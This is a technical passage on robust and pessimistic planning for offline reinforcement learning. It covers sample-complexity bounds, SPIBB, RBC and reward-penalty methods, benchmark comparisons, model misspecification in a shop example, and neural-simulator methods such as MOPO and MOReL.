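The saving also depends on the shape of the set. Shi and colleagues prove that for balls based on the chi-square divergence, which divides each squared error by the nominal probability, robust planning can need more samples than nominal planning. For a radius of about 1, the number of samples needed is on the order of SA/((1 − gamma)⁴ epsilon²).

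### Average reward and unequal radii

Robustness can require extra samples in an L1 ball too. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) study the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted return. This measure would be useless for the shop, where every policy averages 0 because all customers eventually lapse. They assume that, under any policy and any model in the set, the system eventually settles into a single group of recurring states, whatever state it starts in.

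Their bounds replace 1/(1 − gamma) with the bias span. Two starting states may have the same long-run average reward but differ in how much reward the system collects before settling down, and the bias span is the largest such difference under optimal play. H_0 is the span in the sampled system and H_rob is the span in the robust problem, with either set to 1 if it is smaller than 1. The largest L1 radius of any pair is e.

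At each step, the adversary can move at most e/2 of the probability, and each unit it moves costs at most H_0. Some nominal policy therefore has a worst-case average within (e/2) × H_0 of the best possible. If the planner can tolerate a loss clearly larger than this, nominal planning already solves the robust problem. Up to constants and logarithms, the best possible total is then

SA/epsilon² × (the smaller of H_0 and H_rob)

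and for smaller epsilon it is

SA/epsilon² × [(the smaller of H_0 and H_rob) + (e/2) × H_rob²]

Suppose e is 0.02, H_0 is 10 and H_rob is 100. A suitable nominal policy is within 0.1 per step of the robust optimum. A planner who wants to get much closer also needs the samples that the second term requires, which raises the factor from 10 to 110.

This doesn't contradict the result of Shi and colleagues, because they give every pair the same radius, whereas Yang, Chen and Chi allow any radius up to a maximum. If the adversary has the full radius everywhere, it can send the system to the worst state from anywhere, and an argument like the one above limits H_rob to 2/e. The extra term is then never larger than H_rob. If some pairs have a radius of 0, the adversary can't interfere there, and H_rob can be much larger. In many applications, some transitions will be known more accurately than others,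 so unequal radii are probably more realistic.

Yang, Chen and Chi also give a procedure for planners who don't know either span. It computes nominal and robust policies for a range of discount factors, calculates a lower confidence bound on each policy's worst-case average, and picks the policy with the highest bound. The procedure thus uses the data to choose between nominal and robust planning, and it still achieves the best possible order.

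### Logs with uneven coverage

Real logs rarely sample every pair equally. To apply the nominal theorem to such a log, a planner can discard surplus records until every pair has as many as the rarest one. The total required is then of order

1/(share of the rarest pair × (1 − gamma)³ × epsilon²)

If 144 pairs are sampled equally, each accounts for 1/144 of the records. If the rarest pair instead accounts for one record in 100,000, the log has to be about 700 times as large.

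Discarding records is crude, but a better proof can't remove the problem. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate it with a one-step choice in which some actions have very few records. Suppose 99 actions each have a true average reward of 0 and 10,000 records. The hundredth has a true average of −0.5 and a single record, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The nominal planner picks the bad action about 30% of the time, because its single record is sometimes high by chance. More records of the other 99 actions don't help. Jin and colleagues call this selection effect spurious correlation.

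Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps:

1. Start at the last step and work backwards.
2. Estimate the value of each action from the log, using the values already computed for the next step.
3. Subtract a penalty at least as large as the likely error of this estimate.
4. Limit the result to the range of possible returns and choose the action with the highest value.

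If the penalties cover the errors, the loss is at most twice the expected sum of penalties along the path of the optimal policy. Actions that the optimal policy never takes don't appear in the bound. The penalty in step 3 has to cover the error only for the value function the planner has computed, so pessimism itself doesn't require an L1 ball or its factor of 2^S.

The L1 ball has the same advantage when the radii are statistical, because the robust policy's loss depends on the average radius along the optimal policy's path. To turn this into a sample count, suppose that for every pair the optimal policy uses, the pair's share of the log is at least 1/C times the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends there. Substituting these counts into Weissman's radius gives an average radius of at most

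sqrt(2 × C × S × log(S × A × 2^S/δ)/n)

for a log of n records. The total needed is then of order

C × S²/((1 − gamma)⁴ × epsilon²)

In the robust bound, the coverage ratio C replaces the number of actions. C is close to 1 if the log comes from a near-optimal policy. The nominal policy has no such bound. If the log omits a state-action pair that the optimal policy visits, C is infinite and the robust bound gives no guarantee either. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can remove this part of the loss in every problem.

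A fixed radius gives the same allowance to a pair with three records as to one with three million, so the planner can still favor a pair whose estimated transitions are too favorable by chance. Accordingly, Yang, Zhang and Zhang's bound for logged data depends on the rarest pair's share of the log, much as the nominal sample count does. To guard against both scarce data and a changed system, a planner needs to add a statistical radius to the fixed one.

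### When pessimism loses

None of this makes the pessimistic policy better on average. Sometimes the best action is one that the log hardly covers.

Suppose a familiar action succeeds half the time and has 1,000 records. An alternative action has only ten records, and its true success rate is either 0.7 or 0.3. The robust planner uses Weissman's radius at δ = 0.05, and the nominal planner breaks ties at random.

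| True rate of the alternative | Nominal planner switches | Robust planner switches | Average success, nominal | Average success, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 4% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 10% | almost never | 0.48 | 0.50 |

If the two cases are equally likely, the nominal planner succeeds 58% of the time and the robust planner about 50%. Ten records are weak evidence, but they point in the right direction 90% of the time, and the robust planner makes almost no use of them. It does better than the nominal planner only in the second row, by 0.02.

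The balance changes when there are many alternatives with few samples each, as in the earlier example with ten, or when most of these alternatives are bad. In the two-case example, even half the penalty, the kind of compromise Buckman and colleagues favour, would reduce the average success rate to about 54%.

The optimality result of Jin and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns the hardest problems a planner could face. The robust planner in the example protects against the case where the alternative succeeds only 30% of the time by giving up most of the gain in the other case. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on why the log has so few records of the alternative. Ten good results are a poor reason to switch to a treatment that experienced doctors avoided because they had seen it fail, but a better reason if the treatment is merely new.

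## What experiments show as the sample grows

The last example depended on how often a rarely tried action turns out to be good. We can't work that out from theory, but experiments can give some idea. Researchers usually generate a log from a system whose true model they know, give the log to each planning method and calculate the true return of the resulting policy. They repeat this with new logs of different sizes.

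### A website modelled as a grid

The first test by Petrik and colleagues models customers of a website. Its 36 states form a grid, with twelve columns for the stages of a visit and three rows for the customer's condition, such as overall satisfaction. The four actions are left, right, up and down. Rewards depend only on the column. They are between −1 and 3 in the first six columns, −1, −2 and −3 in the next three, and 3, 4 and 5 in the last three. Customers start in the first column, so the planner has to decide whether to cross the three negative columns to reach the highest rewards.

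A move left or right fails 90% of the time in the first row, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and a failed move puts the customer in a random column. The baseline is the best policy for a planner who ignores the rows, so it is sensible but can be improved.

Petrik and colleagues recorded up to about 3,000 moves from a policy that picks actions at random and averaged the results over 40 runs. They compared nominal planning, the reward-adjusted MDP, the standard robust method with its test, and RBC, the approximate method that treats the baseline's own transitions as exact.

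With few samples, the nominal policy could be much worse than the baseline, while RBC improved on the baseline and did significantly better than the other three methods. Petrik and colleagues say the reward-adjusted method may be "extremely conservative". They plot the results on a scale from −20% to 40% improvement, but their text gives no values for individual methods.

They also conclude that RBC reliably finds safe policies, which is hard to establish from an average of 40 runs. A method that failed badly on one log in a hundred would have a 67% chance of showing no failures in 40 runs.

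RBC's success here is a little surprising. One of the two arguments for trusting the baseline's transitions is that the baseline usually produces the data. Here a random policy produced it, so only about a quarter of the records in each state are for the baseline's action. RBC probably did well because the baseline was already decent and RBC departs from it only when another action looks better even in its worst case.

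### The published radius does not fit these results

This problem has 36 states and 4 actions, like the earlier example. In that example, with δ = 0.05 and evenly spread samples, the radius stays at its maximum of 2 for about the first 2,300 samples. At 3,000 samples it is still 1.78, so the adversary can move 89% of the probability.

With a radius of 2, RBC can't improve on the baseline in this grid. All actions in a state earn the same reward, so only the next state matters. For any action other than the baseline's, the adversary can send the customer to the worst state. The baseline's action has a radius of 0, and its average next-state value is at least the worst state's, so RBC keeps the baseline's action everywhere. The standard robust method fails its test and keeps the baseline too. Under the published formula, both methods should show almost no improvement across most of the plotted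 range, but Petrik and colleagues report that RBC gains significantly when the model error is large.

Choosing another δ doesn't resolve this, since even δ = 1, which means no confidence at all, leaves the radius at 2 up to about 2,150 samples. With uneven sampling, the radius for some pairs would fall below 2 sooner, but the adversary could still shift most of their transition probability.

The experiment probably used smaller radii than the formula gives. The paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this, because it reports neither δ nor the discount factor for the grid, and the appendix it cites for the error bounds contains a different proof. The results are therefore evidence that RBC can work well as a heuristic, but they don't show that a planner can get such gains with a 95% guarantee from so few samples.

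### Trading energy with a battery

In the second experiment, the planner has a battery and decides each period how much energy to buy or sell. The state consists of the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price, which takes one of ten levels. Trading wears out the battery, and the reward is the money from the trade minus the cost of the wear. The discount factor is 0.9999.

The planner is given the battery's dynamics and has to estimate only how prices move, which takes ten distributions instead of about a thousand. Its actions don't affect prices, so it can use every recorded price change, whatever the battery's charge. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives an average radius of about 0.5 with 1,000 samples and 0.2 with 5,500, so the ball is small enough to be informative here.

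The baseline comes from solving the problem with the ten price levels merged into three. Petrik and colleagues note in their preprint that low prices are more common than high ones. The simulator is therefore much more accurate for some states than for others.

The results are averages over only five runs, with roughly 1,000 to 5,500 samples. RBC was the best method in most cases, and the robust policy did about as well as the nominal one. But all the differences were tiny, on a plot that runs from −0.20% to 0.15% improvement over the baseline. With so few runs, differences of this size could be luck.

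The robust and nominal policies are similar, as expected. Robust planning mainly changes a decision when some available actions are more uncertain than others. In the energy problem, every action at a given price faces the same uncertain next price, so the nominal planner has no thinly sampled action to overrate.

RBC treats the price forecast as exact if the planner takes the baseline's action and as uncertain if it takes any other action, although the data contain no such difference. This is inconsistent as a description of the market, but in practice it penalizes changes to the baseline, most heavily at rare prices, where changes are riskiest.

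The robust policy in this experiment probably didn't have to pass the acceptance test. With radii this large and gains of at most 0.15%, it would almost certainly have failed, and the robust method would have kept the baseline in every run.

### A hundred thousand logs

In a much larger comparison, Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment 100,000 times and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. The second average measures how a planner performs with an unlucky log, which matters more for safety.

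The first system is a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 everywhere else. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time and to each side 10% of the time. With gamma = 0.95, the baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible return is 0.6, equivalent to reaching the goal in roughly 18 and 10 moves. The baseline generates logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, each a single trip from start to goal.

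On average, nominal planning did better than the baseline but stayed well short of the optimum. Its average performance didn't rise steadily as the logs grew. In the worst 1% of runs it did very badly, sometimes even with very large logs.

The baseline takes some actions very rarely, so even a large log may contain only one or two records of them. The nominal method in this benchmark avoids untried actions because it gives them the lowest possible value. But after a single record, the simulator assigns the observed outcome a probability of 1. Suppose an action points away from the goal, but in its only record the move slipped towards the goal. The simulator then predicts that this action always moves towards the goal, compared with 75% of the time for the correct action. The nominal policy will therefore choose the wrong action every time it reaches that state.

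More data can make this mistake more likely before making it less likely. If the baseline takes an action 1% of the time in some state, the chance that the log contains one or two records of it is about 10% after 10 visits to the state, 59% after 150 visits and 0.3% after 1,000 visits. A large system has many such actions, and they reach this dangerous count of one or two records at different points as the log grows.

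SPIBB, which copies the baseline where records are few, avoided most of these failures. The variant that can also drop uncertain actions stayed above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs and tied for the best average. The original version did slightly worse on both measures, and with a low threshold and ten trajectories, its worst runs fell a little below the baseline. A threshold of 20 made both versions more cautious, but they still came close to the optimum with large logs.

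Laroche and colleagues also tested high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which judges policies by reweighting logged returns instead of using a model. It computes a candidate policy from part of the log and mixes it with the baseline in different proportions. It then estimates each mixture's performance from the rest of the log and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound. HCPI was nearly safe and did slightly better than nominal planning on large logs, but its best setting had a confidence level of only 10%, so its good record doesn't come from a strong statistical guarantee.

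### Robust and reward-adjusted planning in the same grid

The robust policies failed the acceptance test on every log of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. At the baseline's pace, 50,000 trajectories contain at least 900,000 moves, while the system has only 100 state-action pairs. Changing δ from 0.05 to 1 made little difference, as expected, since most of the radius comes from the number of states.

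Without the test, the robust policy did worse than the nominal one on average and in the worst 1% of runs, where its return was too low to appear on the plot. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most records, instead of moving toward the goal.

Robust planning is at a greater disadvantage in this benchmark than in the setting of Petrik and colleagues, who assume that the planner knows the rewards. Laroche and colleagues estimate the rewards too, and their uncertainty set lets the adversary lower each one by up to e(s,a) × R_max. At a radius of 2, the worst-case reward for a poorly sampled move near the goal could be 2 below its estimate, while reaching the goal earns only 1. The policy with the best worst case is then to stay in well-sampled states forever. A planner that knew no reward is negative would have no reason to prefer that policy.

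The reward-adjusted method did much better, but only with careful tuning. Its penalty is a coefficient divided by the square root of N(s,a). With a coefficient of 0.003, it tied with the SPIBB variant for the best average. At 0.002 or less it behaved like nominal planning, and at 0.004 or more it stayed in the middle of the grid, as the robust policy did. Even at 0.003, its worst runs with small logs performed well below the baseline.

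The tuned penalty is far too small for the guarantee to hold. The printed values also look too small to explain the policy's behaviour. With a penalty of 0.004, the discounted total is at most 0.08, which shouldn't be enough to make the planner avoid a goal worth about 0.6. The code may have scaled the penalty differently from the paper.

Laroche and colleagues chose the coefficient by measuring true returns, which requires knowing the true model or deploying many policies. A planner with a real system couldn't have found the right coefficient this way.

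### Data from a random policy

Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with logs from a policy that picks every action equally often, to see how much the source of the data matters. They kept the same baseline for comparison.

Once the log contained 100 trajectories, nominal planning's worst-run average now stayed at or above the baseline, and its performance rose steadily with more data. A random policy also takes longer to reach the goal, so each trajectory contains more records. The reward-adjusted method no longer improved on nominal planning. The robust policy's worst-run average was still too low to appear on the plot.

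SPIBB with a threshold of 20 remained the best method, even though its guarantee assumes that the baseline collected the data. Thresholds of 10 or less were not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories.

With random data, the original version of SPIBB did slightly better than the version that drops uncertain actions. Dropping them had helped with the baseline's data, because a decent baseline rarely takes bad actions, so an action with few records is probably a bad one. In random data, the number of records is unrelated to an action's quality.

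### Weak and strong baselines

The case for caution also depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated MDPs with 4 actions, each leading to 4 possible next states. The number of states is 50 in the main text but 25 in the appendix. They used baselines at nine levels between random and optimal play, and logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal play, nominal and reward-adjusted planning performed best both on average and in the worst runs. It is hard to do worse than a baseline this weak. SPIBB was too cautious with small logs because it kept copying the baseline's bad decisions, but it caught up as the logs grew.

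When the baseline was nine tenths of the way from random to optimal play, SPIBB, reward-adjusted planning and nominal planning had fairly similar average returns. Their worst runs differed more, and Laroche and colleagues count only the SPIBB methods as safe. Their standard is approximate, because they accept a worst-run loss of up to half the distance between the baseline and the optimum, which here is 5% of the distance from random to optimal play.

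These baselines may give SPIBB an unfair advantage. Laroche and colleagues construct them from the true optimal values, with some smoothing and noise, so the baseline's probabilities contain information about which actions are good. A method that copies the baseline gets this information without having to learn it from the data. A real baseline may also contain expert knowledge, but it could have systematic mistakes that this construction doesn't produce.

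### A later comparison with a less favourable baseline

Scholl and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. In their random MDPs, they added a second goal after constructing the baseline, so the baseline no longer pointed to the best route. They also used the Wet Chicken benchmark, with a baseline they designed by hand without using the true model.

In Wet Chicken, a person in a small boat tries to stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. The river has 25 positions, and the reward rises from 0 at the start to 4 at the edge. A boat that goes over returns to the start. The current is stronger on one side of the river, and the turbulence is stronger on the other. The hand-designed policy paddles towards the middle to keep the boat there, but takes a random action 10% of the time. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random actions and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

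Scholl and colleagues ran each method 10,000 times, leaving out the standard robust method because it had done poorly in earlier tests. Methods that lower the value of uncertain actions, such as the reward-adjusted MDP, had the best average returns, especially with large logs. Methods that use uncertainty to limit changes to the baseline, such as SPIBB, did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with small logs.

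Several cautious methods also beat nominal planning on average. In Wet Chicken, the nominal policy's worst-run average was too low to appear on the plot. These results suggest that some caution can improve ordinary performance as well as safety, although each method benefited from a parameter tuned on the true system.

Reward penalties again needed much more careful tuning than SPIBB. The best penalty coefficient was 0.05 for the random MDPs and 2 for Wet Chicken, a 40-fold difference, and Wet Chicken's larger rewards explain only a factor of 4. SPIBB's best thresholds were 10 and 7, so someone who has to guess would be safer guessing a threshold than a penalty.

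Within the SPIBB family, the best method was a new variant of Soft-SPIBB that limits only increases in the probability of uncertain actions. Scholl and colleagues designed this variant themselves, and it has no proof of safety. The original SPIBB methods came last in the family. An earlier benchmark, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, had a similar overall pattern. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB methods were the most reliable in that benchmark and tied with the reward-adjusted method for the best average.

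### How much data a useful guarantee takes

Scholl and colleagues repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with stricter parameters to test how the methods perform when their guarantees are informative. The baseline now took a random action 20% of the time and had a return of 29.5.

They couldn't include SPIBB. To limit the loss to 8 with 95% confidence, it would need about 2.1 million records of an action before changing how often to take it, compared with 7 in the performance test. (The paper gives 1.83 million, which matches δ = 0.95 and not the stated 0.05.)

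They tested their provably safe version of Soft-SPIBB with two error bounds. The first depends only on the number of records, and the second also uses the variance of the observed returns. The third method, DUIPI, estimates the variance of each action's value by following errors through the recursion for the value function, then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value. The table shows the average return in the worst 1% of runs.

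| Steps in the log | Soft-SPIBB, count only | Soft-SPIBB, with variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Both versions of Soft-SPIBB guarantee a return of 21.5 at every sample size, barely more than the return from random actions. A stricter setting raises the guarantee to 25.5, but at a million steps it lowers the worst-run averages to 30.9 and 33.2.

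DUIPI does little more than remove the baseline's random actions until the log has more than 50,000 steps. The return it guarantees reaches the baseline's at 100,000 steps, an average of 800 records per state-action pair, and is much higher than the baseline's by 500,000 steps. However, the guarantee is only approximate because it ignores correlations between errors and assumes that the errors in the values follow a normal distribution.

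All the bounds held in all 10,000 runs, although the planners had asked for only 99%, so they may still be too loose.

### Results by sample size and coverage

The table below collects the results for each method. "Fell below", "stood still" and "improved" are relative to the baseline, and a dash means the study didn't test the method or didn't report a result for it. Coverage counts as even if a random policy collected the data, and as uneven if the baseline collected it or some prices were rare. The sample sizes are only roughly comparable, because a trajectory contains many records. The entries for the robust method in Laroche and colleagues' grid include the acceptance test.

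| Samples and coverage | Nominal | Reward-adjusted | Standard robust | RBC | SPIBB | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, even | Fell below | Probably stood still | Probably stood still | Improved | – | Petrik and colleagues, website grid |
| Few, even (up to 20 trajectories) | Fell below in the worst runs | No better than nominal | Stood still | – | Fell below in the worst runs at thresholds of 10 or less | Laroche and colleagues, grid with random data |
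| Moderate to many, even (100 trajectories or more) | Improved | No better than nominal | Stood still | – | Improved most | Laroche and colleagues, grid with random data |
| Few, uneven | Improved on average, fell below in the worst runs | Improved on average, fell below in the worst runs | Stood still | – | Improved, with slight exceptions at ten trajectories | Laroche and colleagues, grid with baseline data |
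| Few, uneven, weak baseline | Improved most | Improved most | Stood still | – | Improved less | Laroche and colleagues, random MDPs |
| Moderate, uneven | Within about 0.2% of the baseline | – | About the same as nominal, probably without the test | Best in most cases, by a tiny margin | – | Petrik and colleagues, energy trading |
| Many, uneven | Improved on average, sometimes fell below in the worst runs | Improved | Stood still | – | Improved, close to the optimum | Laroche and colleagues, grid with baseline data |
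| Range of sizes, uneven | Fell far below in the worst runs | Best average | – | – | Better than reward-adjusted in the worst runs | Scholl and colleagues, Wet Chicken |

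## When the true system lies outside the ball or the simulator is a neural network

In the experiments so far, each log came from the system in which the policy would later run, and the planner's table had the right states. Weissman's inequality requires both conditions because it assumes the N(s,a) records for a state-action pair are independent draws from one fixed distribution, P*(·|s,a). If they aren't, P* can lie far outside the ball however many records there are, and the policy can earn less than the return the planner guaranteed. Neural simulators also usually have no meaningful counts to put into the formula.

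### What the sample count leaves out

| Error | How it could arise in the shop |
|---|---|
| Missing state variable | Retention depends on how long ago a customer last bought, which the log omits |
| Merged states | The shop puts students and families in one "active" state to keep its table small |
| Change over time | A rival opens after the log ends |
| Hidden cause of logged decisions | Staff sent vouchers to customers they already expected to stay |
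| Wrong reward | More customers redeem vouchers than the shop assumed, so a voucher month earns 7 and not 8 |
| Dependent records | A postal strike affects every customer in the same month |

The theorems of Petrik and colleagues still hold if the planner makes the radius large enough to cover the error from a missing variable or a new rival, but the formula that sets the radius from sample counts does not account for either.

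The ball contains only transition models, so the planner needs a separate bound to cover reward errors. Merging states can create these errors even if the shop knows each customer's margin, because customers in one group may bring in different amounts. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes unknown rewards as common when planners group states.

When records are dependent, their number overstates how much information they carry. Suppose the 8,000 records of an action come from eight months, with 1,000 customers in each. If the outcomes of any two customers in the same month have a correlation of 0.01, the 8,000 records carry about as much information as 730 independent ones, and the radius should be more than three times as large. More data help only if they cover more months.

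### Two guarantees that are false

Suppose half of the shop's active customers open its app in a given month. Of these, 95% stay active for another month, compared with 65% of the rest, and neither newsletters nor vouchers change these figures. Staff send vouchers to everyone who has opened the app and newsletters to everyone else. The log records which of the two each customer was sent, but not whether they opened the app.

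With 8,000 records of each treatment, the simulator predicts a 95% retention rate for customers who are sent vouchers. The radius at δ = 0.05 is only 0.038, so the worst-case return of sending everyone vouchers is 49.4. The true retention rate is 80%, and the true return would be 28.6.

The acceptance test doesn't catch this. In the simulator, the current policy looks like a coin toss between the two treatments, with a best-case return of 34.2, so vouchers pass easily. The current policy actually earns 32.1, and the shop loses 3.6 per customer by switching. More records would move the guaranteed return even further from the true one, because it rises towards 55.2 as the log grows.

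Merged states can have the same effect even when the staff make no hidden choices. Suppose vouchers keep 90% of customers who got a newsletter the month before, but 70% of those who got a voucher. The shop currently sends newsletters, which keep 80% of customers regardless of what they received the month before, and its 8,000 voucher records all come from one-month trials. Its table has a single active state, regardless of what the customer last received.

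The worst-case return of vouchers is then 38.6. With 80,000 newsletter records, the best-case return of newsletters is 36.4, so vouchers pass the test again. But only the first voucher works as well as predicted, and the true return of vouchers is 25.5, compared with 35.7 for newsletters. The trials correctly measured the effect of a voucher on the customers who received one, but the new policy changes which kind of customer is in the active state.

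### Adding a margin, or running a trial

The planner can add a fixed allowance to the statistical radius, but choosing its size is hard. In the app example, the true L1 error for vouchers is 0.3, which the shop can't infer from the log. The shop can instead ask how large an error would change its decision. If it knows that the current policy earns 32.1, vouchers fail the test once the total radius reaches about 0.23, which corresponds to a retention rate 12 percentage points below the estimate. Someone who knows how staff chose the recipients may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

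A radius of 0.3 would be too cautious for a shop whose log has no such fault. Suppose newsletters are known to earn 35.7. Even if every voucher customer on record had stayed, the worst-case return of vouchers would be 34.0, so no amount of data could justify switching to vouchers.

Held-out data are of limited help. If the shop sets aside part of its log, the voucher customers in that part have also opened the app, and 95% of them stay. Holding out the latest months can reveal a change that has already happened, but not one that happens after deployment.

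A randomised trial does much better. If the shop sends vouchers to 100 active customers chosen at random, about 80 will stay, compared with a prediction of 95. That gap is nearly four standard errors, and the vouchers cost the shop at most 200 in margin. But the trial has to resemble the new policy. In the second example, a one-month trial would confirm the 90% estimate, and the problem would appear only when the same customers received a second voucher. A hospital may also be unable to test a doubtful treatment on randomly chosen patients.

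### Robust planning over merged states

Planners often merge states deliberately because the full table is too large to solve. For this case, *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) uses an L1 ball differently, to limit how the original states within a group may be weighted.

The method needs a log that records the original states, and a rule that assigns each of them to a group. It then works as follows:

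1. For each original state, estimate the reward and the next group after each action.
2. Give the states in each group starting weights that sum to 1.
3. Let the adversary change these weights by up to a chosen L1 distance, which can be different for each group and action.
4. Solve the resulting robust MDP, and use each group's action in all its original states.

A distance of 0 gives ordinary aggregation with fixed weights. A distance of 2 lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst state in the group. Because the constraint is an L1 ball, the sorting procedure from earlier finds the worst weights. Petrik and Subramanian show that a selection algorithm can replace the full sort, which makes the running time linear in the number of states in the group.

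A policy's robust return is a valid lower bound if the set contains the weights the policy produces, which are its discounted shares of time in each original state of the group. This always holds when the distance is 2.

Suppose a longer trial has recorded what happens when the shop's customers receive a second voucher. If the shop always sends vouchers, 31% of its discounted active customer-months follow a newsletter and 69% follow a voucher. These weights differ by an L1 distance of 1.37 from those in the original trials, where every recipient had previously received a newsletter. Ignoring sampling error, ordinary aggregation with the trial weights gives vouchers a return of 42.1. Robust aggregation that allows a distance of 1.37 gives exactly the true return of 25.5, and allowing a distance of 2 gives 21.6. The shop keeps newsletters in both robust cases.

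The theory compares the robust policy with the best policy that takes the same action throughout each group. Let epsilon be the smallest possible value of the largest error when a single number per group stands in for that policy's value function. Then

loss with ordinary aggregation ≤ 4 gamma epsilon/(1 − gamma)²

loss with full robustness ≤ 2 epsilon/(1 − gamma)

At gamma = 0.99 and epsilon = 0.1, these bounds are 3,960 and 20. With rewards between −1 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 200, so only the second bound is informative. As with the L1 ball around transitions, the planner now needs a good approximation of only one good policy.

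Rectangularity is also easier to defend here because the original state behind a merged one can differ from visit to visit, whereas an error in a transition probability stays the same. Petrik and Subramanian point out that this variation fits an adversary who chooses again on each visit.

The researchers tested the method on keeping a pendulum upright, with states merged into a 40 × 40 grid. Both robust and ordinary aggregation solved the standard problem easily. The researchers then added a reward at a steep tilt that only a poor policy could collect, and the robust method was much more stable as this reward grew. They designed the change to expose the weakness of ordinary aggregation, so the test gives little evidence of how often that weakness matters. They acknowledge that some problems won't benefit from robustness, but it added little computation. One update took 8.7 milliseconds with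 ordinary aggregation and 8.8 with full robustness.

The method doesn't cover sampling error, because the main theorems assume a full sample of the original system. The adversary is also limited to original states that appear in the log. If the shop has never sent a customer two vouchers in a row, or doesn't record what each customer received last month, the method can't reveal the risk of sending a second voucher.

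### Why the table does not extend to continuous states

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so the same state almost never occurs twice. N(s,a) is then 1 for a few pairs and 0 for all others, and the formula gives a radius of 2 everywhere.

Dividing the state space into cells restores the counts only for small systems. The pendulum has two state variables, so 40 cells per variable give 1,600 states. A simulated one-legged hopper, a standard test problem, has eleven state variables. Even ten cells per variable would give 100 billion states. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013) avoids a table of values by approximating the robust value function with a weighted sum of features. This makes planning feasible in large problems, but the planner still needs an uncertainty set.

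L1 distance is also a poor measure of spatial error. Suppose a model predicts where a robot arm will stop, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and its predictions are 4 mm off. The L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions is 1.91, close to the maximum of 2, although 4 mm may make no difference to the task. Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability has to move, would be 4 mm. But using it to bound the return requires assuming that the value function changes only gradually with position, which is usually impossible to verify.

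A neural network can predict transitions in states that the log doesn't contain, because it generalises from similar ones. But without repeated visits to a given state and action, there is no simple way to bound its error there. Three systems from 2020 to 2022 illustrate the main substitutes researchers have tried for such a bound: penalising uncertain predictions, halting in unfamiliar regions and training the model as an adversary.

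### MOPO: a penalty for uncertain predictions

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from almost the same argument as the lemma on compounding errors. They assume that some function u(s,a) is an upper bound on the model's error, and they lower each reward:

adjusted reward = r(s,a) − lambda × u(s,a)

If u bounds the L1 error and lambda is gamma R_max/(1 − gamma), this is exactly the reward-adjusted MDP, with the same lower bound on the true return. The chosen policy's true return falls short of any other policy's by at most twice that other policy's total penalty in the learned model. The chosen policy should therefore do little worse than the policy that collected the data, because the model is most accurate on the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits.

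The implementation replaces both u and lambda:

1. Train several neural networks on the log, each predicting a mean and a standard deviation for the next state.
2. Use the largest predicted standard deviation among the networks as u(s,a).
3. Choose lambda by hand.
4. Train a policy on short simulated runs with the adjusted rewards.

The adjusted reward from the L1 argument can still be used, but it no longer guarantees a lower bound, because nothing ensures that u is at least as large as the error. Yu and colleagues say that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) likewise describes the uncertainty estimates used in practice as heuristics.

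A predicted standard deviation also differs from an L1 radius because it includes randomness in the system itself, which more data doesn't remove. After a million rolls of a die, the L1 radius would be close to zero, but a penalty based on the standard deviation would remain. The penalty can also be too small, because in a region without data the networks may make inaccurate predictions with a small standard deviation.

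According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the uncertainty in such methods typically comes from disagreement between networks, which is closer to a measure of missing data. Disagreement wouldn't have helped in the app example, because every network trained on the shop's log would predict 95% retention for vouchers.

### MOReL: halting in unknown regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the theoretical version, a pair is known if the planner can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions is at most alpha. A known pair keeps its learned transitions and its original reward. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the system stays forever and receives the lowest reward at every step.

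This resembles an L1 ball with only two sizes of radius. Unknown pairs get at least as much caution as a radius of 2 would give them, and known pairs get none. Errors at known pairs can therefore still make a policy look too good, by up to

2 gamma R_max/(1 − gamma)² × alpha

plus a term for errors in the starting distribution. This is the earlier lemma with the error measured in total variation. At gamma = 0.99 and R_max = 1, an alpha of 0.01 allows an overestimate of 198, almost the whole range of possible returns. The lower bound is useful only if the model is extremely accurate at every known pair.

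The loss bound has another term, which depends on when the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. If T is that time, the term is

2 R_max/(1 − gamma) × (expected value of gamma^T)

With the same gamma and R_max, it is 73 if the optimal policy always reaches an unknown pair at step 100, and 1.3 if the policy always does so at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a loss of about this kind in the worst case.

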